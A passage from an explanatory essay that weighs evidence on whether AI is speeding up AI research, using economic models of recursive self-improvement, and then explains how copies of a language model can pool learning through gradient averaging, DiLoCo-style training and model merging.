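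Public records of discoveries offer another check, and they do not depend on benchmarks or staff impressions. In a note of 14 August 2026, *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined such records in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. Algorithms are the most relevant here, because better ones can make training cheaper. But public records are a poor guide to the pace inside one company, because it may keep useful discoveries secret for commercial reasons. Public counts can also rise because more people are looking.

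### How both bodies of evidence can be true

METR's assessment and the failed papers seem to conflict only if "speeding up research" and "doing research" mean the same thing. A simple example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks:

| Part of the project | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code and analysing results | 6 weeks | 0.5 weeks |
| Waiting for experiments to run | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
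| Choosing the question and judging the results | 1 week | 1 week |
| Total | 10 weeks | 4.5 weeks |

The researcher finishes the first part 12 times as fast and might well report a twelvefold gain, since that part used to fill most working days, but the whole project goes only 2.2 times as fast. An agent that tries to do the project alone may fail completely, because it has nobody to do the last week's work of choosing and judging.

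The numbers are invented, but real cases show the same pattern. AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel by 23%, which cut training time by 1%. Claude's 52-fold speed-up on a test program and the share of code it writes also measure only parts of the work, while METR's figure of about two is for the whole.

The programmers in the 2025 trial fit the pattern too. They already knew their projects thoroughly, so AI had less to offer them, and they had to spend time checking what it wrote. A researcher who writes a quick script for a single experiment can accept code that the maintainer of a large public project would reject. Models also improved a lot between early 2025 and late 2026, so a slowdown in early 2025 is compatible with a speed-up by late 2026.

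Differences in access explain some of the remaining disagreement. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, notes that AI companies have stronger models than the public and run them with far more computing power. Outside researchers who test agents on a modest budget may therefore underestimate what the companies can do. This argument needs caution because it can be used to dismiss any negative result. Anthropic's own staff also told METR that AI worked mainly as an assistant.

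There is therefore fairly good evidence that AI speeds up the work of Anthropic's researchers, but poor evidence that it can do research autonomously. Speeding up researchers does not automatically lead to autonomous research. In the example, even an AI that wrote code and analysed results instantly would shorten the project only from 4.5 weeks to 4. Any large further gain would have to come from running experiments faster, needing fewer of them, or letting AI make the judgements that people still make.

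## Would that speed-up feed on itself?

Public data do not show that AI progress can keep accelerating without a growing supply of people, chips and money, but the data are too limited to rule it out. In the most detailed calculation so far, nine economists estimated that the feedback is a little over half as strong as it would need to be for that to happen. One of their inputs is very uncertain, and using another published estimate of it reverses the result.

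A doubled pace, such as the one METR reports for Anthropic, could be a one-off gain or the start of a compounding process. Suppose a company needs 12 months to develop a new model, and AI cuts this to six. If the speed-up is a one-off, every later model also takes six months, so ten models take five years instead of ten. If it compounds, each model shortens the work on the next. If the time halves at every step, the models take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and the company could finish any number within a year.

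No company could keep to that schedule, since training alone takes weeks or months. But the schedule shows why people who expect compounding think superintelligence could arrive so soon. The two cases look identical when the first fast model comes out.

### A model of research that gets harder

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research effort turns into technological progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Its central equation is

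growth rate of A = R<sup>λ</sup> · A<sup>−β</sup>.

- A is the level of software. If developers need half as much computing power as before to train an equally good model, A has doubled. Between 2019 and 2026, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of about 700.
- R is research effort.
- λ (lambda) measures how well added effort pays. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth. If it is 0.5, twice the effort gives only 1.4 times the growth, for instance because researchers duplicate one another's work.
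- β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth that the same effort produces by 29%.

When people do all the research, R depends on hiring. A tool that permanently doubles everyone's output makes A grow faster at first, but researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, and growth drifts back to its old rate. The help from AI has to keep growing to sustain the doubled pace.

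If AI does all the research, better software also provides more or better researchers on the same chips. If R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is A<sup>λ−β</sup>, which rises over time only if λ is greater than β (λ/β > 1). Each doubling of A takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the last. The table shows two cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.35, β = 0.5 |
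|---|---|---|
| λ/β | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 7% less | 11% more |
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 15 months |
| Ten doublings together | 45 months | 100 months |

At a constant pace, ten doublings would take 60 months. In the first case, progress accelerates gently. In the second, it continues but slows down, even though AI does all the research. A λ/β just above 1 is enough for self-sustaining acceleration but far too low for superintelligence within a year.

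Taken literally, the first case also leads to infinitely many doublings within seven and a half years, so the pattern must eventually break. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies one limit, the generation time, which is how long it takes to go around the loop once. Growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If a company always needs at least a month to train and test a new model, growth may still be faster than exponential, but it won't head towards infinity at a fixed date.

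### Estimates of λ/β

When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to triple every year, which gives a ratio of exactly 1. They also list other estimates of software progress, and these give very different ratios if effort still triples each year:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied λ/β |
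|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining (the first, largest stage of training), small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 2.1 |

The growth of research effort is also uncertain. Estimates of staff growth at the leading companies range from doubling to tripling each year, and they count all employees, not just researchers. If effort had only doubled each year, the middle estimate would be 1.6 instead of 1.0.

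Researchers estimate software progress indirectly. They calculate how much models improved, subtract what extra training compute should have contributed, and attribute the rest to better software. Good public figures for training compute end in 2024, so any error in later figures carries over into the estimate of software progress.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a similarly wide range in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. These estimates don't support a much stronger claim, because the range includes both of the worked cases.

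The model's other assumption, that effort rises in proportion to A, is doubtful when the extra effort comes from running more copies. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026), Naam reviewed experiments with many agents working in parallel. He found that additional agents get through a list of problems faster but soon stop helping with harder ones. He called these some of the strongest diminishing returns he had seen, but acknowledged that there were few experiments.

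METR has compared AI and human effort by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test, in which six AI models tried to speed up a small language model's training, which volunteers had already made very fast. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each further 1% of speed-up. Given up to $10,000, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%. AI was cheaper than people only on budgets below a limit that ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. Returns therefore seem to diminish faster for AI effort than for human effort, at least for models from the first half of 2026 on a task with few easy gains left.

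### If experiments need chips that AI labour cannot replace

A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to test it by training a model. AI can supply more ideas and write the code sooner, but it cannot supply the chips needed to run those tests. How much the speed-up feeds on itself therefore depends on how well AI's additional labour can make up for missing compute.

Suppose labour and experimental compute count equally and can partly replace each other, so that research effort is the square root of their product (economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function). A hundred times as much labour with the same compute then gives ten times the effort. Because effort rises only with the square root of A, progress accelerates only if λ/β exceeds 2.

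If labour and experimental compute can barely replace each other, the limit is much stricter. One example is the formula R = 2 / (1/L + 1/E), where L is labour, E is experimental compute, and both start at 1. While E stays at 1, a hundred times as much labour raises R only from 1 to 1.98, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2.

Several facts suggest the limit is real. In 2024, OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research compute for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. Contributors to the small-model project that METR studied said most of their time had gone into ideas that didn't work, and researchers often have to run an experiment to find that out. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that many improvements in training methods help large models more than small ones. Such a method adds little until the company has the chips for a larger model, and small experiments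 may not reveal its value.

Researchers may also be able to work around a shortage of chips. Better software lets many experiments run with less computing power, and better judgement can reduce the number needed. Anthropic tested this judgement by comparing Claude's research decisions with those of its staff. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the previous year's models.

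OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. In the November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. If they are right, agents can already make up for losing that much compute. However, this is an opinion about a hypothetical trade, and it gives little evidence about whether agents could make up for a second cut of the same size.

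In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute by looking at how AI companies had balanced staff and chips as their relative prices changed. Labour replaced compute fairly easily in one version of the analysis, but hardly at all in the other, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the result inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, which would be a much better test but expensive.

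Data could also hold the loop back. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that training data written by AI has worked mainly for tasks with checkable answers, and that AI will probably need new methods before it can learn from as few examples as people do. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, made a broader version of this argument to Patel in *AGI is still 30 years away*. He compared the term "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", since mechanical power was only one of many things that changed together, along with farming, transport, law and finance. His argument is a reason to expect limits, but it doesn't identify which one would stop AI research or when.

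### The economists' 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise research effort for the loop to sustain itself. This lets them avoid assuming that AI does all the research.

Their answer combines two numbers. The first is the ratio λ/β, which they set at 1, so 15% more research effort eventually gives 15% better software. The second comes from past models: the index rises by 6.5 points whenever training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume that better software has the same effect. A 15% improvement in software therefore raises the index by about 0.15 × 6.5, or one point. If each new point raises research effort by 15%, it eventually leads to one more point. If each point raises effort by more than 15%, progress accelerates without any outside help.

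They then compared this threshold with a rough estimate of the actual effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when trials had found no clear benefit from AI for programmers. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff thought Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, so each point gained leads to a little under 0.6 of a further point.

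A loop of this strength can't keep accelerating progress on its own, but it still has a large effect. One point gained from new chips leads to another 0.56 points, which lead to another 0.32, and so on, with the total approaching 2.3. If people, chips and money keep growing at a steady rate, the pace of progress likewise settles eventually at 2.3 times what it would be without the loop. A loop with exactly half the strength needed to sustain itself would double the pace and hold it there. METR's estimate for Anthropic is therefore what one would expect from a loop well short of sustaining itself. The full effect would take time to build up, though, so a doubling within a year might point to a stronger loop.

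All the inputs predate METR's November report, which came out seven weeks after the paper. The estimate of software progress is from 2024, the figures for staff growth run to 2025, and the productivity survey is from April 2026. Three of them could change the result:

- **Software progress.** If software improves tenfold a year, as the highest published estimate has it, λ/β is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. The observed 9% would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. With the 2.5-fold estimate for large models, the threshold rises to 18%.
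- **The fourfold gain.** Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also describes the work of people, while research effort includes the experiments, so the real effect per point is probably below 9%.
- **The growth of AI labour.** OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The paper leaves this out of its figure for research effort because nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on it.

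Anthropic's later staff polls are weak evidence, but they show that the conclusion could change quickly. If Claude now makes people 12 times as productive, the average gain since February 2025 is still below the threshold of 15% per point, provided that the newest internal model scores higher than Opus 4.8. But the productivity gain that staff reported doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest model. By the same crude method, the gain per point between those two models was above the threshold unless the newest model scored at least 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5.

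A better model also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to a better model. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their equations but leave it out of their estimate, partly because they expect it to be slower. A company could therefore keep speeding up its progress even if its software loop is too weak to sustain the acceleration by itself, for as long as customers and investors pay for more chips and data.

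On the other hand, a real acceleration could still fade. If the code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. The gains may also be narrow. AI might get much better at making training cheaper, because a computer can check that work, and then train models that are better at similar work but little better at anything else. According to the paper, a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

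Two of its authors called their estimate "very loose and meant to be a first draft" in a separate note for METR. They did not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper is best read as a list of what to measure and a first guess that the loop is still too weak.

### Naam's larger gap

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, is more sceptical. In his September article, he estimated that the loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, while the economists' figures imply about 1.8 times. Naam expects AI to do research autonomously eventually, but thinks that diminishing returns at every step would still prevent a runaway.

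Much of Naam's case concerns how far AI is from doing research alone. According to OpenAI's figures for January to July 2026, its agents completed only 86% of real research tasks without help, even when the tasks would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. Naam would have expected them to reach that rate on tasks of between four and 11 hours, based on the index scores of OpenAI's models and how the index usually relates to METR's benchmark tasks.

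This gap weakens forecasts that treat benchmark results as a measure of real research. It is weaker evidence about how strongly the speed-up feeds on itself, because researchers can step in when an agent gets stuck, and METR found that Anthropic's speed-up comes mainly from people using AI as an assistant. An agent that fails one short task in five can still save a lot of time if its mistakes are easy to spot.

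The 80% standard also hides progress on longer tasks. OpenAI's November update shows that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two- to four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks. If some short tasks fail because the request was unclear or a tool was broken, a better model won't fix those failures, and the 80% figure will barely change while the agents become much more useful.

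After METR's report, Naam replied to the November data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He adjusted OpenAI's figures for unclear tasks and faulty tools and still got an 80% task length of 16 minutes. Google DeepMind's own data gave about nine minutes. He calculated that predictions from the index were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and that the gap had widened since June.

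He accepts that Anthropic has sped up, but attributes much of the change to the company catching up with its competitors. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that a large part of the speed-up came from budgets and other resources growing faster. They did not settle how much AI contributed.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra drew the opposite conclusion from the same report. The day after METR published it, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She took no part in the assessment and had not seen the removed evidence. She argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers far more, and she estimates by how much in three steps:

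1. Capabilities depend on both software and training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to more than double its pace to double the total. If the two used to contribute equally, for example, software now has to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. She gives them equal weight in a Cobb–Douglas function, so the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in software progress, or about four to nine times.
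3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, she thinks the necessary gain may be around ten times.

She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which no amount of hiring could achieve. She also notes that the speed-up is close to the twelvefold gain in the staff polls. If better models speed up the researchers further, the pace keeps rising, and a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

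The first step is sound if training compute grew no faster than before. The second depends on how well labour can replace experiments. If labour can barely replace them, no increase in labour could have tripled the pace of software progress. A doubling caused mostly by AI would therefore be evidence against the strictest version of the compute bottleneck, unless Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips for experiments. The agreement with the polls adds little evidence, because people have badly overestimated their own speed-up before and Cotra says the true figure could be much higher or lower than ten.

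Her third step also counts against the extrapolation. If AI has to help more each month just to keep the pace at double, a doubled pace does not imply a further rise. The loop exceeds its threshold only if AI's help grows faster than ideas get harder to find, and one year of data from one company cannot show that it does. In the worked case with a λ/β of 1.2, the pace increases by only about 7% with each doubling of software, so extrapolating to superintelligence within a year requires a much stronger loop than one that merely sustains itself.

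### Replies to the November findings

Some critics think that money explains more of Anthropic's progress than AI does. *Iron Makes Iron* reports that Seb Krier of Google DeepMind and David Holtz of OpenAI were both sceptical, and that sceptics noted, among other things, that the published evidence is thin and that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR is confident that training compute was not the cause, but this does not fully answer the critics, because a company also buys chips for experiments and for running agents. A speed-up that depends on those purchases will last only as long as the budget keeps growing.

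OpenAI's results are the best available comparison. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that, on a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found that its models' rate of improvement had increased only slightly. Its researchers were using AI heavily at the time. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth a day.

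If heavy use of AI were enough to double a company's pace, a doubling should have shown up at OpenAI too. The effect may not have had time to appear, since much of the increase in use was very recent. OpenAI may also have been improving faster than Anthropic to begin with, which would fit Naam's view that Anthropic was catching up. The comparison still makes it harder to treat Anthropic's doubling as the normal result of using AI for research.

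In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi, who expects fast progress, considers superintelligence in 2027 a substantial possibility but warns against treating it as the baseline. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research that year at somewhat under 50%. He notes that past data are noisy and that a small error in the rate of acceleration can greatly shift a predicted date. Forecasters have also underestimated the speed-up. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with her modelling, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

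METR looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration and, according to Infobae, saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. METR said it was not confident in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the project. Anthropic removed the supporting analysis from the published report, so economists cannot use it to improve their estimates of how well AI labour replaces chips.

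## How quickly can copies of a model pool what they have learned in their weights?

Copies of a model that train together can pool what they learn every few seconds without losing anything. Copies can also train separately for about 20 minutes at a time and still produce a good model. Copies trained on different subjects from start to finish are much harder to combine, and averaging their weights usually loses part of what each one learned. Once a model is in use, the fastest published methods take hours to turn users' experience into new weights.

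### Copying a model

A model with a trillion 16-bit weights can be sent over a link of 400 gigabits per second in 40 seconds. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) uses this speed as its example of a fast connection between data centres. Over a one-gigabit link, about the speed of good home broadband, the transfer takes 4.4 hours. Each machine that has the model can pass it on, so over 400-gigabit links the number of copies can double every 40 seconds and exceed 1,000 in about seven minutes.

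However, copying works in only one direction. The new weights overwrite anything different that a copy on the receiving machine had learned. Pooling is harder because every copy has to end up with what all of them learned.

Copies of a model can send each other far more bits than speech carries without learning correspondingly more. Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits, while a sentence carries a few hundred at most. But suppose a trillion-weight model trains on a single sentence. Nearly every weight changes slightly, so the full list of changes takes up trillions of bits. The list contains no more information about the world than the sentence does, because a computer calculated it from the sentence and from weights that the other copies already have.

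Sending the sentence would take far fewer bits than sending the weight changes. But exchanging weight changes saves computation, because one copy processes the text and the others receive the result. People cannot do this because a teacher cannot transfer changes in brain connections to a student. Hinton is right that digital copies have an advantage here, but the ratio of trillions of bits to hundreds greatly exaggerates it.

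### Averaging gradients

When a company trains a large model, identical copies compute gradients from different slices of the data, and all of them apply the average. If one copy computes an increase of 0.03 for a weight and another computes a decrease of 0.01, both raise it by 0.01. When the slices are the same size, the average equals the gradient one copy would have computed from all the data. A hundred copies can therefore do in one step what would take a single copy about a hundred times as long.

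This is the process Hinton describes, and he calls it "very democratic" in the interview transcribed by CEOInterviews.

The copies differ only briefly, though. Charles and colleagues estimate that one step takes about 26 seconds for a model with 405 billion weights. During the step, each copy has a gradient that the others lack, but afterward the copies are identical again, so they don't become experts in different subjects, such as law and chemistry.

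Constant averaging also requires very fast connections. In simulations by Charles and colleagues, copies of the 405-billion-weight model needed a link of about 324 gigabits per second to spend 95% of their time computing instead of waiting. Every copy also has to finish each step before any can start the next, so one broken chip can stop them all. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google simulated training on 2.4 million chips that each fail about once a year, which means one fails every 13 seconds. The system did useful work only 40% of the time, even though it could continue with fewer chips after a failure.

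### Why more copies eventually stop helping

The gradient from one document reflects partly what would improve the model in general and partly the peculiarities of that document, which are noise. Averaging over more documents reduces the noise, but halving it takes four times as many. Once the noise is small, adding copies to process more documents changes the direction of the average gradient only slightly. After each average, the copies have to update their weights before they can calculate the next gradient.

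In 2018, McCandlish and colleagues proposed that training has a critical batch size, where a batch is all the data that the copies process in one step. Up to the critical size, a model learns about as much from each document as it would with smaller batches, so doubling the number of copies nearly halves the number of steps. Above it, the model learns less from each document, and the extra copies save little time.

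Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured this limit directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They continued training partly trained models for two billion tokens at different batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that left the model about as good at predicting text as smaller batches did. The limit was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. It was similar for models with one billion and seven billion weights.

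If every copy reads one such document per step, 4,096 copies reach the limit. Bostrom's billion copies would be about 240,000 times that number. Training on a trillion tokens in batches of the critical size takes about 60,000 sequential steps, however many copies share the work.

The exact figure depends on the training. Earlier research found that the critical batch size grows with the total amount of data, and Charles and colleagues report that averaging less often also allows larger batches. The limit therefore doesn't set a fixed maximum number of copies, but it does mean that a million copies won't necessarily learn a million times as fast as one.

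### How long copies can stay apart

Copies can average their weights less often if each one trains alone for many steps first. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced a method of this kind, federated averaging, in 2017. A server sends a model to many devices, such as phones, and each device trains it for a while on its owner's data. The devices return only their changed weights, so the data stay on the devices. The server then averages the weights and sends out the result.

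Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted this to language models. Each of M copies starts from the same weights, θ, and takes H steps on its own data to reach its own weights, θ<sub>m</sub>. The system then calculates the average change,

Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ<sub>1</sub>) + … + (θ − θ<sub>M</sub>)],

and treats it as if it were a gradient. Instead of simply moving to the average of the copies, the shared model also keeps some momentum from earlier rounds, which greatly improved the results. Eight copies trained this way did as well as copies that averaged at every step, with 500 times less communication.

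Charles and colleagues tested the method on models of different sizes. The copies averaged their weights every 30 steps, and together they trained on the same amount of text as an ordinary training run. The table shows the change in loss relative to ordinary gradient averaging. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a negative figure is an improvement.

| Model size (weights) | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
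|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

More copies meant a higher loss, but the increase was smaller for larger models. A 1.1% higher loss is equivalent to making the model about 11% smaller, according to the relationship between size and loss that the researchers measured. For the smallest model, the 3.9% increase was equivalent to losing a third of the weights. The trend may not continue indefinitely, since the increase with four copies was no smaller at 10 billion weights than at 2.4 billion. However, the researchers tuned the larger model's settings less thoroughly.

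They also varied how long the copies trained between exchanges, up to 300 steps. Longer gaps raised the loss, but less so for larger models. For the 405-billion-weight model, 300 steps would take more than two hours, and the copies would need a link of only about 13 gigabits per second instead of 324. That calculation covers only communication, and they did not train a model of that size to test how well it would perform.

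*Decoupled DiLoCo* also lets the copies run at different speeds. A central program collects part of the weights from whichever copies are ready, averages them and sends the result back while training continues. A five-billion-weight model trained this way on eight groups of chips averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training, and its training used about a hundredth of the bandwidth. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that sometimes failed, the new system did useful work 88% of the time and the ordinary one 58%.

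Pooling instantly may not be the best policy, because an update based on one copy's experience is noisier than one based on several. In one experiment, Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a small model on a mixture of faster and slower chips. When the central program updated the shared model as soon as any one copy was ready, the average score on image tests was 25.7. When it waited for all eight copies, the score was 37.6, but the faster chips stood idle for part of the time. A short wait, which let several copies contribute to each update, gave a score of 37.0 with no idle time.

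The largest public test took place over the ordinary internet. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight powerful data-centre chips could join, and at least 70 participants did. In each round, up to 20 participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds combining the results.

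To make the exchange this short, each participant sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 weight changes, rounded to two bits each. The rest stayed on the participant's machine and could go out in later rounds. The messages were more than 146 times smaller than a full list of weight changes, which is further evidence that most of the bits in a full list are not needed.

Covenant-72B was about as good as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained in the usual way on nearly twice as much text. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where Meta's model scored 65.6%, but it did worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with 80.6% against 84.3%. The two models were trained on different data, so their scores don't isolate the effect of training over the internet. Meta's model also dates from 2023, and some later centrally trained models are much larger, such as DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024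 with 671 billion weights. The results show that training over the internet works for a model of substantial size, but not that it matches the best centralised training.

Anyone could participate, and a bad contribution would damage everyone's copy, so a checking program tested a sample of contributions by measuring whether each one made the model better at predicting text. It also compared the improvement on the participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data, to catch people who had copied somebody else's work. On average, about 24 participants submitted changes each round and 17 had theirs accepted.

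Bostrom imagined copies that synchronise every hour, and the copies of Covenant-72B did so nearly three times as often. But they were all learning to predict the next word in similar web text, which always contained the right answer. Douillard and colleagues reported in 2023 that DiLoCo also worked well when the copies trained on different kinds of data. Even then, the copies returned to shared weights after every round, so none could drift very far.

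### When two good models make a bad average

Copies that learn separately for longer can reach different solutions to the same problem. A network with two weights, a and b, shows why averaging the copies' weights can fail. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and it should produce four times the input.

One copy learns a = 2 and b = 2, which is correct because 2 × 2 = 4. Another copy learns a = −2 and b = −2, which is also correct. Averaging their weights gives a = 0 and b = 0, and a network with those weights always outputs zero.

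Now suppose both copies start from a = 2 and b = 2, and must learn to multiply by 4.2. One changes a to 2.1 and the other changes b to 2.1. Averaging the weights gives 2.05 for both, which multiplies the input by 4.2025. This is almost exactly right because the shared starting point kept both copies close to the same solution.

The units inside a large network can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network does, so two networks can store the same skill in different positions. Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, review experiments in which averaging two networks with completely separate training histories drastically reduced accuracy. Networks that had shared the early part of their training could be averaged without that drop. Some researchers have also rearranged one network's units to match another's before averaging.

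Models with different architectures (internal designs) cannot be averaged directly. If one has 80 layers of 8,192 units and another has 48 layers of 4,096, most weights in the first have no counterpart in the second. For two companies' chatbots to share knowledge, one would therefore have to learn from the other's output, a process called distillation.

### Merging specialists

Merging means combining the weights of models that were trained separately. The easiest case is a "model soup", which Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022. They fine-tuned one model several times for the same task with different settings, then averaged the weights. In one version, they added each model to the average only if doing so improved accuracy on separate data. Yadav and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 used merging.

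Copies that each learn a different subject before they merge are closer to the popular picture of knowledge sharing. But if eight copies have each changed different weights, averaging their weights equally dilutes each change to an eighth of its size.

Task arithmetic, a method by Ilharco and colleagues, tries to correct this. It subtracts the original model's weights from each specialist's to get a "task vector", the list of everything that specialist changed. It then adds the task vectors together, multiplies the sum by a number λ, and adds the result to the original model:

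merged weights = original weights + λ × (sum of the task vectors).

With eight specialists, λ = 1/8 gives the plain average. A larger λ keeps more of each change but also enlarges any conflict between specialists whose training changed the same weight in different ways.

TIES, by Yadav and colleagues, is designed to reduce these conflicts. It first discards each specialist's smallest changes, which are mostly noise. For each weight, it then checks whether the remaining changes add up to an increase or a decrease, and averages only the changes in that direction. If three specialists changed a weight by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.4, the plain average is about +0.13. TIES ignores the third change and gives +0.4, which keeps more of what the first two specialists learned but loses what the third learned at that weight.

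Yadav and colleagues compared these methods on Google's PaLM-2 models, with between one and 64 billion weights. They trained specialists in eight kinds of task, such as summarising and answering questions, then merged two to eight of them. A score of 1 means that the merged model did as well on each task as the specialist in that task. These are the results for the eight-billion-weight models:

| Original model | 2 specialists | 8 specialists |
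|---|---|---|
| Plain PaLM-2 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| PaLM-2 already trained to follow instructions | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Merging eight specialists built from the plain model lost more than half of their performance. The losses were much smaller when the original model could already follow instructions, and larger models generally merged better. At 64 billion weights, the instruction-following models merged almost equally well with every method, including plain averaging. A score of 0.86 does not mean that the merged model kept 86% of what the specialists had learned, because a stronger original model performs better on the tasks even before the specialists are trained.

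Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, produced 10,866 merged models of up to 72 billion weights. Their specialists had studied nine subjects, including algebra, biology and programming. The average loss over all nine subjects followed a simple formula:

loss = L + A / (k + b).

Here k is the number of specialists, and L, A and b are constants for a given model size and method. L is the loss the merged model would approach with an unlimited number of specialists. If b is zero, five specialists give 80% of the improvement available beyond the first one, and nine give 89%. In the experiments, merging five or six specialists achieved most of the gains.

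The two teams tested their merged models differently, so this result may not contradict the one with plain PaLM-2, in which adding specialists made the merged model worse. Yadav and colleagues tested a merged model only on the subjects of the specialists in it, so each added specialist gave the model another task to do. Wang and colleagues tested every merged model on all nine subjects, so an added specialist could help with a subject the others didn't cover. Wang and colleagues' specialists also had much in common, because another model, DeepSeek-R1, had written all the solutions they trained on.

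The formula dilutes knowledge that only one specialist has. Every specialist has equal influence, so each one's share of the total change is 1/k. As k grows, the merged model approaches the original model plus the average of everything the specialists learned. Changes they have in common survive, but a change that only one of them made shrinks towards zero. If one of 1,000 copies has learned that a function has a new name, a plain average keeps a thousandth of that change.

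Ordinary training also dilutes rare examples, but only within one step. If the model still gets the new name wrong when the example comes up again, the gradient pushes the weights further in the right direction. A one-off merge has no such correction, because no later step tests whether the merged model retains what each copy learned.

### Better specialists can merge worse

*From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) found that more accurate specialists can produce a less accurate merged model. When the researchers trained language specialists for 2,048 steps instead of 256, the specialists' average accuracy rose from 78.2% to 81.9%, but the accuracy of the merged models fell by at least 2.4 points with every merging method. Image models showed the same pattern.

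Later work suggests that the right amount of training depends on the merging method. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained specialists in five fields, from mathematics to safety, for between a quarter and five times the length that worked best for each specialist alone. Plain averaging got much worse with overtrained specialists. Methods that discard many of the weight changes worked best with specialists trained well past their own optimum. These models had at most four billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

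Both results make it harder for copies to learn as much as they can separately and then merge. Each copy would have to stop learning at a point that suits the merge, which may not be the best point for the copy itself.

### Merging compared with training on everything

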